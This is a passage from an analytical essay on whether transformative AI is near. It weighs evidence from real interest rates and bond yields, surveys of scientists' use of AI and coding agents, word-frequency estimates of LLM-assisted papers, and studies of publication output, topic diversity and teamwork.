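The historical data fit the theory, but they are limited. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds were followed by higher growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. The US data begin in 1999 and the comparison ends in 2022, so only a few starting years have 20 years of later growth. Chow and colleagues add evidence from inflation forecasts for 89 countries. None of this evidence comes from a period when anyone seriously expected growth of 30%.

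In the earlier post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. If markets are usually right, low rates are evidence against early automation that doesn't depend on observing laboratories.

### Objections to the interest-rate argument

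The simplest version of the argument treats growth as more of the same consumption. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", since it could also bring goods that nobody can buy today. Someone who expects a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to her life might save more to afford it. Chow and colleagues consider new goods in extensions of their model, but the objection makes it harder to say how far rates should rise.

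The part about extinction also assumes that people will act on their fear. A person who thinks AI may well kill everyone might still save, because her savings matter only in the futures where she survives. Parents may have other reasons to save.

Uncertainty and inequality could even push interest rates down. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, and the investment firm PIMCO thinks this could lower real rates in the medium term, even if AI raises growth later. In Maresca's (2025) model, people who anticipate transformative AI accumulate wealth for strategic reasons and accept lower returns on productive capital to do so. But expectations alone could still put significant upward pressure on interest rates in his model well before any breakthrough.

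Bond prices around the release of new AI models provide a more direct test, and the result doesn't fit the simple theory well. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

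Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases using forecasts of when general AI will arrive from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The typical forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 and did not change significantly around the others. To check whether chance could explain the pattern, they compared the real dates with 5,000 random sets of dates from the same years. Yields still fell when they dropped any one, two or three dates, although dropping some combinations made the fall statistically insignificant.

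If the simple theory is right, faster AI progress led these investors to expect slower growth in consumption or less risk of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Neither is an obvious reaction to a better model. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. The gains from AI might go to shareholders, leaving the buyers of safe bonds poorer than they had expected, or to wealthy people who save most of what they earn. Or AI might improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, so we don't even know whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates.

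### What do interest rates in 2026 show?

Real rates are no longer low. In November 2025, the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 1.843% (Enna, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*, 2025). A year later, the same kind of auction produced a real yield of 2.903%, the highest since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). The 30-year real yield was 3.19% on 23 November 2026. But ten-year real yields have been much higher, reaching 4.41% in January 2000 (*US-Anleihen*, 2026).

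In March 2026, when the 30-year rate was 2.75%, Halperin noted that it was the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below where it would be if markets believed what people in San Francisco believe. He told the Mercatus Center that rates could show that investors don't confidently expect growth of 10 or 30% a year, but that it would be hard to tell from rates whether they expect 5%.

The limit is even tighter when investors consider transformative AI possible but not certain. Suppose they see a 30% chance that a bond's final payment will be worthless to them, because by then they will be either dead or too rich to care. By rough arithmetic, that takes at most 30% off the bond's price, which over 30 years adds only about 1.2 percentage points to the yearly yield. Ordinary changes in monetary policy and government borrowing can move yields by as much. If the 30-year rate shows no clear rise, that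 is therefore evidence against investors being nearly certain of transformative AI, but it can hardly rule out that they see a 30% chance of it.

The same arithmetic can also convert the past year's rise of about one percentage point in the ten-year real yield into a probability of transformative AI. If investors had given it no chance in November 2025, and AI explained the whole rise, they would now see about a 10% chance of it within ten years, or somewhat more if they expected it late in that period.

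AI probably explains much less than the whole rise. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent increase in long-dated yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth (about 14% of the increase) to hopes of higher productivity and growth, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. ING considers inflation and government deficits more important. Its estimate covers ordinary yields and ordinary productivity gains, so it doesn't support the idea that investors now expect explosive growth.

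The column *Can Wall Street keep partying while bond markets burn?* (2026) gives a more optimistic interpretation of the figures. It argues that investors expect strong growth, because real yields rose while the inflation expectations implied by bond prices stayed below their May peaks. But it also warns that the extra return investors demand for holding long-term debt had reached a 12-year high, which would suggest that they were worried about something other than growth.

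AI companies are also borrowing heavily, which raises interest rates whether or not the technology succeeds. The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) reports that in one week in autumn 2026, the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology shares fell 5.5% and ten-year yields fell about 0.17 percentage points. Yields may have fallen because investors became less hopeful about AI's effect on growth, or because they expected AI companies to sell fewer bonds.

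Low real rates in 2023 gave sceptics a reasonable argument. Real rates near 3% are compatible with both a modest chance of transformative AI and an ordinary mix of inflation, deficits and heavy borrowing, so they should move the 30% estimate very little in either direction.

### Are scientists the wrong people to watch?

Interest rates at least respond to the whole economy, whereas a survey of scientists covers a small part of it. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work throughout the economy, and that AI will automate a large share of other jobs before it can fully take over research. If so, a country's laboratories could look fairly normal even after its offices, shops and warehouses had changed a great deal.

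The argument's first premise is that formal research and development (R&D) contributes little to growth. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to privately funded R&D, and Epoch AI estimates that adding public research brings the total to about 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth. More equipment and buildings per worker account for about half of the growth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

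Wage data support the same conclusion. The United States spends about twenty times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour. Epoch AI estimates that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more R&D.

One reply is that research is worth far more than researchers are paid for it, because other people copy discoveries without paying. Epoch AI accepts that this could be true but doubts that it changes the conclusion. It calculates that even if R&D caused all the productivity growth that extra capital and labour don't explain, 1% more R&D spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour. In the podcast, Erdil's colleague Matthew Barnett added that an AI company can't charge for benefits that go to everyone else, so it would still have little reason to devote most of its computing power to research.

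Barnett's point about incentives is stronger than the comparison of percentages, because adding 1% to all labour takes about twenty times as many workers as adding 1% to research labour, yet raises output only about five times as much on Epoch AI's main figures. A limited number of AI workers could therefore raise output more in research at first, although the R&D figure also includes equipment, which reduces the advantage. Ordinary work offers the larger total gain once AI workers are plentiful, but the period when they are still scarce matters more for early signs.

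Another reply is that AI research is a special case, because AI that improves AI could set off a feedback loop. Epoch AI thinks such a loop would be about as likely as not if progress depended only on researchers' effort. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and more effort may not make up for a shortage of it. If the elasticity of substitution between effort and computing power were 0.7, a value from US manufacturing, the loop would die out before AI software became ten times as efficient. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research itself.

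Epoch AI took 14 tasks of medical scientists from a US occupational survey and guessed that just six, such as writing articles and grant applications, needed only abstract reasoning. Of the five most important tasks, only one did. The others included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. If reasoning is easier for AI than physical work and long projects, much of a medical scientist's job will be hard for it to do.

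But research practice can shift visibly long before AI does the whole job. A medical scientist who hands six of her 14 tasks to AI spends her week very differently, even if the other eight keep her fully employed. Epoch AI's argument is a good reason to doubt that research will be fully automated first, but a weaker reason to expect laboratories to look unchanged.

It does weaken the inference from unchanged laboratories to the economy as a whole. Suppose the person in the worked example had asked about transformative AI instead of automated research, and Epoch AI had persuaded her that, if transformative AI were near, the probability of a visible shift in laboratories would be only 0.4. Finding no shift would then lower her estimate only from 30% to about 27%. She would learn more from founders, because their first hires often do the ordinary work that Epoch AI expects AI to take over early,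 such as bookkeeping and customer service. If Epoch AI is right that waves of automation will disrupt ordinary jobs before growth takes off, a lack of change across all those jobs would be much stronger evidence against transformative AI than a lack of change among scientists.

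## How many scientists use AI, and do they produce more?

Scientists may be a late indicator of transformative AI, but they leave unusually good records of how they work. Surveyors can reach them by email, and every paper they post has a date and often thousands of words of prose. These records show that most scientists now use AI for something and that those who do publish more than those who don't, although it is much harder to tell whether AI is the reason.

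### What the surveys ask

In June 2024, two German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, asked all their employees how they used AI tools at work. According to the Max Planck Society's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), which summarises an article in *Research Policy*, 6,215 researchers gave complete answers and were broadly representative of researchers at the two organisations. Of these, 25.9% used AI tools at least once a day, and 22.2% never used them for work. The survey covered all kinds of AI tools, so a physicist who ran an image classifier counted as a user, as did one who asked ChatGPT to correct her English.

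Respondents could select several uses, and the most common included testing ideas, writing code and drafting papers. Researchers used AI more for the tasks that took most of their time, and half said they used it to work faster. The survey also included a small test that showed respondents a picture of a visual phenomenon and asked them to write a prompt that would get an LLM to identify it. Only 21% succeeded, even though the LLM needed to identify it in only one of ten attempts. If that is typical, many researchers were still at the bottom of the productivity J-curve in mid-2024.

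Elsevier, a large publisher of scientific journals, emailed a questionnaire to researchers in August and September 2025. Its report, *Researcher of the Future*, draws on 3,234 responses, weighted by region. It found that 58% had used AI tools for work, up from 37% in 2024. The press release, *Elsevier’s global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025), lists what they used AI for: finding and summarising recent research (61%), literature reviews (51%), drafting grant proposals (41%), analysing data (38%) and drafting papers or reports (38%). These are presumably percentages of AI users rather than of all respondents, since 61% is more than 58%. If so, only about 22% of all respondents had used AI to analyse data.

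Another publisher, Wiley, surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025 and found that 84% used AI (*AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*, 2025). In Elsevier's survey, taken at almost the same time, 58% had used AI tools for work and, according to a summary of *Researcher of the Future*, 84% had used them at some point. The wording of the question probably explains most of the gap between Wiley's 84% and Elsevier's 58%.

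Both publishers have a commercial interest in the subject. Elsevier sells AI research tools, including Scopus AI and ScienceDirect AI, as China Daily reports, and Wiley provides content to AI developers. Wiley's most favorable figures are its weakest because they rest on researchers' opinions of their own work. Knowledgespeak's *AI adoption among researchers has reached 84% as expectations undergo major adjustment* reports that 85% of the researchers surveyed say AI has made them more efficient, and nearly three-quarters say they do more and better work.

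Regular use was less common in an academic survey of sociologists. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of respondents used generative AI at least weekly. They used it mainly for help with writing, and much less for planning, data collection or analysis. Sociologists who called themselves computational differed surprisingly little from the rest.

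All of these figures measure adoption. In the previous section's worked example, finding widespread adoption raised the probability that automation is near by only one percentage point, from 30% to 31%, so whether the true figure is 58% or 84% hardly affects that estimate. Whether researchers hand whole tasks to AI matters much more.

### How many use agents?

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, conducted in February and March 2026. While 81% had used generative AI in their research, only 20% used a command-line coding assistant, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, more than once a week. Given a dataset and a research idea, the most capable of these tools can write an analysis, run it, interpret the output and try again.

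Use ranged from 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists to 6% of public health researchers and 4% of education researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers used coding agents weekly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. A survey that mostly reaches heads of research groups could therefore miss any changes agents are making to how people spend their weeks.

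The most common use of AI among these researchers was writing code to analyse data, which 97% of agent users and 77% of other AI users had tried. Only a third of all users had ever had AI draft prose. By contrast, Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's records, scientists and engineers in January 2026 used ChatGPT mostly for writing and communication and least for analysis and calculations. The difference may be because Anthropic's respondents all worked with quantitative data.

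Anthropic sells Claude Code and recruited respondents by offering access to its paid accounts, so its 20% figure is probably too high for social scientists as a whole. The figure may also overstate automation, since someone who asks an agent for two lines of code twice a week counts as a regular user. On the other hand, the question left out people who use agents only through ordinary desktop apps.

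*How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* (Yang, 2026) measured actual use and found a much lower figure. Among scientists who had linked their research identifier to a profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about 2.1% used Claude Code in February 2026. The share was at most 3.4% even in economics and the social sciences, the fields with the most users. This method probably misses people who keep their code private. It also covers only one agent, but that can't explain much of the gap, because 86% of the agent users in Anthropic's survey used Claude Code. Yang projected that the 2.1% would reach about 10% by the end of 2026 if growth continued at the same rate.

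OpenAI (2026) estimated how long a person would need for each task that researchers gave its products between 21 June and 20 July 2026. Among the fifth of researchers in each field who used AI most, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks estimated at four hours or more, compared with 3.5% among the others.

The long tasks were only seven requests in a hundred, but they could represent most of the work. If each of the other 93 requests saved a person ten minutes, the long tasks would make up almost two-thirds of the total time saved. However, OpenAI only counted requests, and some of the long tasks may have failed or needed hours of correction.

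| Survey or count | When | Who | What it measured | Share | Run by a company with an interest in AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Planck Society | June 2024 | 6,215 researchers in Germany | AI tools at least daily | 26% | No |
| *Researcher of the Future* | August–September 2025 | 3,234 researchers worldwide | AI tools for work | 58% | Yes, sells AI research tools |
| *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* | August 2025 | 2,430 researchers worldwide | Any use of AI | 84% | Yes, supplies AI developers |
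| Alvero and colleagues | Published 2026 | Sociologists | Generative AI at least weekly | About a third | No |
| Anthropic | February–March 2026 | 1,260 social scientists | Generative AI in research, ever | 81% | Yes, sells AI |
| Anthropic | February–March 2026 | The same | Coding agents more than once a week | 20% | Yes, sells the leading agent |
| Yang | February 2026 | Scientists with linked GitHub profiles | Claude Code | 2.1% | No |

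### Estimating AI use from the words in papers

Researchers can also look for traces of AI in what scientists publish, which avoids the problem of who chooses to answer a survey. It is better to estimate the share of AI-assisted papers in a large collection than to judge each paper separately. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that software that labels individual texts as human or machine-written is unreliable on edited text and biased against people who write in English as a second language.

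The method works because LLMs overuse hundreds of words. "Delve" is the famous example, but many are ordinary. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applied the method to 1.2 million biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025, using 379 such words. One of them, "these", appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, whereas the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. If the prediction is right, LLMs added the word to at least 17% of abstracts.

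That figure is too low, because an LLM can add "these" only to an abstract that would otherwise have lacked it. Of every 100 abstracts, 67 would have lacked the word and 17 of those gained it, so the share with AI assistance is at least 17/67, or about 25%. In general, if *q* is the observed share of papers with the word and *h* the share expected without LLMs, the minimum is

(q − h) / (1 − h)

This is still a minimum, because it assumes that every AI-assisted abstract contains the word. If only 80% of them did, 36% of abstracts would be AI-assisted.

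Holzwarth and colleagues got closer to the true figure by counting papers that contain at least one word from a long list. Almost every AI-assisted paper should contain one of these words, so the minimum comes close to the actual share. In tests on simulated papers, the method was accurate to within two percentage points. They estimate that 77% of full papers from 2025, and 89% of those from December, show signs of AI assistance. Their estimate for 2024 is 52%, compared with 12 to 16% in studies that relied on the simple gap between observed and expected word frequencies.

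The long list doesn't make the predicted frequencies more reliable, because nobody can observe how often scientists would have written "these" in 2025 if LLMs didn't exist. The method probably counts some people as users who only picked up LLM words from reading AI text, and misses some users who have learned to delete those words. "Delve" became less common after it became notorious in early 2024, while other marker words continued to spread.

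Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, tried to allow for this. They analysed 207,111 astronomy papers and counted marker words in proportion to each paper's length. They learned what AI-assisted astronomy papers look like each year from 392 papers whose authors said they had used a language model. The difference in vocabulary between assisted and unassisted papers shrank by more than half between 2023 and 2026, so a method that held the difference constant would show a drop in AI use when AI-assisted writing had only become harder to detect.

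An estimated 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 had AI assistance. Ordinary statistical error gives a range of 46% to 62%, but the estimate depends far more on the baseline, which is how often certain words would have appeared without LLMs. Other reasonable baselines raise the estimate to as much as 80%, and it never falls below 36% in any of the checks.

Neither study can show how much the AI did. A paper counts in full even if an LLM rewrote only one paragraph. Several signs suggest that most of the AI use is help with language. Almost all the astronomers who disclosed AI use said they had used it for grammar, clarity or editing. In biomedicine, Holzwarth and colleagues found marks of AI in 68% of passages from discussion sections but only 32% of equally long passages from methods sections. They estimate that 37% of 2025 papers from countries with mostly native English speakers had AI assistance,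 compared with 72% from other countries.

Text analysis can also miss the uses of AI that would matter most. If an agent did the whole analysis and a biologist wrote it up herself, her prose would show no trace of AI. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese grants, notes that "use" can mean anything from translation to advice on a research question, and that outsiders can rarely verify it. The word counts show a visible shift in how scientists write, since the change stands out clearly from the earlier trend, but they can't show whether scientists do experiments differently.

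### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

The best-known study of LLMs and scientific output is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025). It covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They come from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The main comparison leaves out papers on AI itself because that field was growing quickly for other reasons.

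To identify LLM users, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how its word choice differed from the originals. They counted an author as an adopter from the month of that author's first abstract that resembled the rewritten ones. They then compared how many papers each adopter posted before and after that month, relative to similar authors with no sign of LLM use. After adoption, output was higher by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN.

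Because the study compares each author with her own past, the result can't simply reflect that adopters were always more productive. But authors may start using LLMs just when they would have posted more papers anyway. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher spends 2022 at the bench and posts four papers about the results in 2023, as she would have done without AI. If she has an LLM polish one of them, the rise in her output looks like an effect of the LLM. Authors also can't count as adopters until they post something, and the more they post, the more chances the detector has to flag them. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that adoption may depend on productivity in this way and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

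The gains were largest where help with English was most valuable, which suggests that LLMs are responsible for part of the increase. Enthusiasm alone wouldn't explain this pattern. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who likely need more time to write in English, gained 43% on arXiv and about 89% on the other two servers. Researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%. All the data are from before agents became common, so if the effect is real, it comes from assistance.

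*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference, but it is mainly about earlier machine learning. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise research that uses AI as a method, for example to classify images or predict protein structures. Having ChatGPT edit a draft would not count. Only 0.75% of the papers qualified.

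Scientists who used AI in this way published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists among them first led a research project 1.37 years earlier. Much of this difference may have existed before they used AI. *This Time Is Different* (2026), which compares generative AI with two previous waves, describes how machine learning used to require expensive computing and expert collaborators. Scientists who could get both were likely to have larger grants and better-connected colleagues than average. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, and concluded that AI itself contributed. But two people with equally good early records can still differ in ambition and in the money they raise later.

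In Anthropic's survey, researchers who regularly used coding agents started about 10% more empirical projects over six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, and posted about 75% more working papers. They did not submit more papers to journals. Submissions may catch up with time, because few people had used agents for long, or agents may help more with starting a paper than with finishing one. Anthropic warns that the early adopters may have been more productive to begin with. It is also running an experiment that gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code, which would remove this bias.

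### Has the total number of papers risen?

If AI makes individual scientists more productive, the total number of papers should also rise, unless AI users' extra papers displace those of other scientists. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that arXiv received 230,322 papers between January and August 2026, 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025. Submissions to its mathematics list grew by 33.5%.

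The number of papers was already rising before ChatGPT, from an estimated 1.92 million articles worldwide in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022. Estimates of how far recent totals exceed the old trend are also imprecise, because they depend on the year the trend starts. Nee and colleagues put the mathematics list 37% above its pre-ChatGPT trend if that trend starts in 2018, but 62% above if it starts in 2020.

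They therefore prefer a comparison with other fields. They combined 18 other arXiv lists into a "synthetic" mathematics, in proportions that closely followed real mathematics up to the end of 2025. In 2026, real mathematics had 11.9% more entries than the synthetic version, and reasonable variations of the method give between 9.6% and 14.9%. Hardly any gap had opened in the three years after the release of ChatGPT. The share of active authors in mathematics who posted at least five papers in eight months rose from 2.45% to 3.80%.

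But when Nee and colleagues used this method to predict 2025 from earlier years, it missed by 6.6% in the other direction, a little over half the size of the 2026 gap. Among the 15 fields the method could track well enough, mathematics showed the largest break, which would happen by chance about one time in fifteen. The comparison also can't show that AI caused the increase, and the 11.9% excludes any boost AI gave all fields equally. The timing fits the idea that models only recently became useful for doing mathematics, as distinct from helping mathematicians write.

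The individual and total figures can be checked against each other. If half of arXiv's authors used LLMs and each posted 36% more papers, the total would be about 18% above the old trend. Using a trend that starts in 2018, Nee and colleagues find that the number of physics papers was 18% above trend in 2026, and the total for arXiv was 37% above. A large effect on individuals is therefore plausible, but the trend is uncertain enough that an effect half or twice as large is also plausible.

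### Do more papers mean more knowledge?

A research group can publish more papers without adding knowledge, for example by splitting one cell biology study into three. As a better measure of quality, Kusumegi and colleagues used whether a preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They compared this with the complexity of the writing, measured by sentence and word length.

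More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among preprints without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted ones. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. Polished, complicated prose used to be a rough sign that an author had taken care, but an LLM can now produce it in seconds for a weak study as easily as for a strong one.

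Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI text often disguises weak science. That may be true, but reviewers might also recognise the style and mark the paper down for it, however good the research. The finding is about how complexity relates to publication among AI-assisted papers, so it doesn't by itself show that those papers are worse on average than others.

Either way, editors lose a quick way to sort submissions just as they receive more of them. They may rely more on an author's reputation or university instead, which would hurt the non-native English speakers whom LLMs have helped most.

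Citations are a common alternative measure, and AI does better on them. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI as a method receive nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers. But citations partly reflect how many people work on a subject, and AI has been fashionable for a decade. The same study found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used a model to place each paper in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and found that batches of AI papers spread out 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Scientists also engaged with one another 22% less in follow-up work.

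The study's abstract describes this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that science covers. The measurement supports a weaker claim, since it compares AI research with other research, and AI papers were under 1% of the total. Scientists tend to use machine learning where there are large datasets, so it is not surprising that their work clusters there. This clustering would become a problem for science as a whole if most researchers moved to the same topics.

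LLMs may even broaden what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted LLMs became 12% more likely to cite books, and cited works that were about four months newer on average and no more famous than before. After Microsoft added an LLM to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened a wider variety of documents than those who came from Google. Scientists can read more widely while working on a narrower range of topics, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

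The task model gives a further reason to doubt that more papers mean faster progress. If writing was never the bottleneck task, speeding it up frees time but doesn't produce discoveries sooner. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth, a neuroscientist and journalist, borrows the image of adding lanes to a motorway when the hold-up is at the tollbooth. Peer review is one such bottleneck, because each additional paper takes up hours of other scientists' time. Researchers seem to expect something like this. In Anthropic's survey, 88% thought that AI makes social scientists more productive at writing publishable papers, but 70% were less optimistic about what it would do for their field.

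### How have journals and funders responded?

Many journals have asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but this has achieved little in astronomy. In 2025, 0.81% of astronomy papers included a disclosure, or about one for every 66 papers that Saad and Ting estimate had AI assistance. They checked 150 papers in which their software had found no disclosure, and it had missed none. Some journals may not require authors to disclose simple language editing, so some authors who used AI without disclosing it may have followed the rules.

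Conferences have tried stricter rules. In August 2025, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of LLMs in papers for its 2026 meeting and held them responsible for any errors the LLM made. ICLR could reject papers that broke these rules without reviewing them.

On 17 July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of biomedical research, announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher, starting with its 25 September deadline. It said AI tools could let one person submit enough applications to strain the review process. It also said it would not regard applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas.

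On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced that it would no longer take review articles (summaries of existing research) or position papers (arguments for a point of view) unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and LLMs had made it quick and easy to write papers without new results. The change did not apply to ordinary research papers.

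The limits on the number and type of submissions are more practical than disclosure rules because nobody has to work out whether AI wrote a text. But the NIH cap also applies to a researcher who writes seven applications without AI, and a doctoral student with a useful survey of her field in computer science may have to wait months for a journal's decision before she can post it on arXiv.

Limits on submissions will also make AI's effects harder to measure. If a biologist used agents to write twenty good grant applications next year, NIH's records would include at most six of them.

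## Have research topics and teams changed?

Marker words show that LLMs changed how scientists write. Three studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether scientists also study different things or divide work differently within a team. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends continued largely unchanged after 2022. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) found that a smaller share of each team now takes part in most research activities. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) made the strongest claim, describing a "broader reorganization" of science.

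The three studies measured different things, and the changes they found are mostly small. That accounts for much of the disagreement.

### Are papers becoming more alike?

Bekkerman and colleagues analyzed 1.25 million papers in computer science, physics and mathematics from arXiv, and 1.22 million in the health and life sciences from the archive PubMed Central. For each measure, they calculated yearly averages and fitted a straight line that could bend in 2022. They counted a trend as broken only if chance would produce a bend that large less than 1% of the time.

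Vocabulary changed most clearly. Of 14,484 word forms, 796 surged after 2022 (such as "underscore"), 199 declined (such as "good" and "happen"), and 71 rose and then fell. The change was largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics. In the arXiv papers, a sample of the surging words stayed about twice as common in abstracts as in the main text throughout the decade, so their use grew at the same rate in both.

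The usage trend changed for about 7% of the everyday words that Bekkerman and colleagues tested. They call the affected vocabulary negligible because the papers they studied contain tens of millions of different words, but most of those must be rare names, codes and technical terms. The 7% figure is therefore a fairer measure of how far LLMs altered scientific prose.

To measure topic diversity, they picked random pairs of papers from the same discipline and year and calculated how far apart each pair was. They turned each paper into a list of its terms, with each term's share of the total. If P and Q are two such lists and M is their average, the distance, which statisticians call the Jensen–Shannon distance, is

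D = √(H(M) − ½·H(P) − ½·H(Q))

where H is entropy, a measure (here in bits) of how widely a list spreads over different terms. Identical lists have a distance of 0, and lists with no term in common have a distance of 1. If one paper divided its terms equally between "protein" and "cell culture", and another between "protein" and "polymer", the distance would be 0.71. Real papers overlap so little that the typical distance is about 0.98.

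Mathematics and physics hardly changed. Computer science papers became steadily more alike, by 0.016 over the decade, as the field concentrated on deep learning, but this started long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly afterwards. When Bekkerman and colleagues compared papers by all their words, the health and life sciences looked more worrying, because both lost diversity more than four times as fast after 2022.

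Much of that loss came from boilerplate. Biomedical journals have been standardising their formats, so more papers contain the same passages on licences, ethics approval and competing interests. This shared text helped to make papers look as if they covered the same topics. Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases from a second version of the measure, which compares papers by their technical terms, and neither discipline then showed a significant bend. The phrases included "data curation" and "funding acquisition", which are headings from the statements in which authors declare who did what.

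The correction may remove slightly too much, because the list also includes "statistical analysis" and "experimental design". If researchers were converging on the same methods, removing these phrases would hide some of the evidence. For the health sciences, one test after the correction favours a faster loss of diversity by about seven to one, but without the 2025 figures it slightly favours the opposite conclusion. The case against an LLM-driven loss of diversity is therefore good for computer science and mathematics, but weaker for biomedicine.

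### Do scientists work in more fields?

A discipline can keep the same spread of topics while its members change what they work on. Suppose ten biologists each study a different protein, and later each divides her time between two of the ten. If the number of papers on each protein stays the same, two papers picked at random will be as different in topic, on average, as before, but every biologist now works on twice as many proteins.

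Zheng and colleagues studied the publication histories of 775,323 scientists, most in or near biomedicine, and assigned each paper to one of 26 fields. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, which is 15.6% above the level projected from the 2011 to 2022 trend. The share who published in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%. Scientists also began to cite work further from what they had cited in the previous three years, although that distance had been smaller in 2022 than in 2011.

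Moving from biochemistry to engineering is a bigger step than moving from biochemistry to immunology, so Zheng and colleagues also used an index that takes distance into account:

RS = Σ p_c · p_k · d(c, k)

Here *p* is the share of a scientist's papers in a field, *d* is the distance between two fields, and the sum runs over every pair of fields. Two fields are close if the same papers tend to cite both. A scientist who splits her papers equally between two fields at a distance of 0.4 scores 0.2. If she writes nine papers in one field for every paper in the other, she scores 0.07. The average score rose from 0.176 in 2022 to 0.199 in 2025, 13% above the earlier trend.

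Part of the increase may come from the sample. Everyone in it had at least three papers in PubMed Central from 2023 to 2025, which favours people who had recently published a lot, and people who publish more usually appear in more fields. The increase remained when Zheng and colleagues adjusted for each scientist's number of papers, so the sample can't explain all of it, but the raw rise from 2.3 to 2.8 fields may well overstate the change.

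They also tested whether the scientists who moved were the ones using LLMs. They estimated from word frequencies that the AI-written share of an average paper rose from 5% in 2021 to 19% in 2025. The 5% is presumably false positives, since ChatGPT did not exist yet. They compared 244,062 authors whose recent papers scored above 15% with 211,911 who scored below 5%, matching them by field, career stage, recent output and type of country.

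Heavy users of LLMs already worked in more fields than other scientists before 2022, and the gap widened afterward. Zheng and colleagues conclude that adventurous scientists were more likely to take up LLMs, and that LLMs may have reinforced their tendency to work across fields.

The second half of that conclusion is uncertain because Zheng and colleagues matched countries using only four groups, based on income and whether English is widely used. A Chinese author could therefore be matched with a Brazilian one. Movement into new areas increased most in the group of poorer non-English-speaking countries, and they think Chinese authors account for most of that increase. If Chinese scientists both used LLMs more and broadened their research for some other reason, such as new funding priorities, the gap would widen even if LLMs had no effect on what anyone studied.

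Papers in the major fields were also spread more evenly across about 3,000 topics after 2022. Science as a whole has therefore not yet narrowed its focus in the way Hao and colleagues found in AI-based research.

### Who does what in a team?

The simplest measure of teamwork is the number of authors per paper. Bekkerman and colleagues found that after 2022 this number kept rising at its earlier pace in nearly every discipline and region. The main exception was computer science in Asia, where the yearly increase grew from 0.22 to 0.31 authors per paper.

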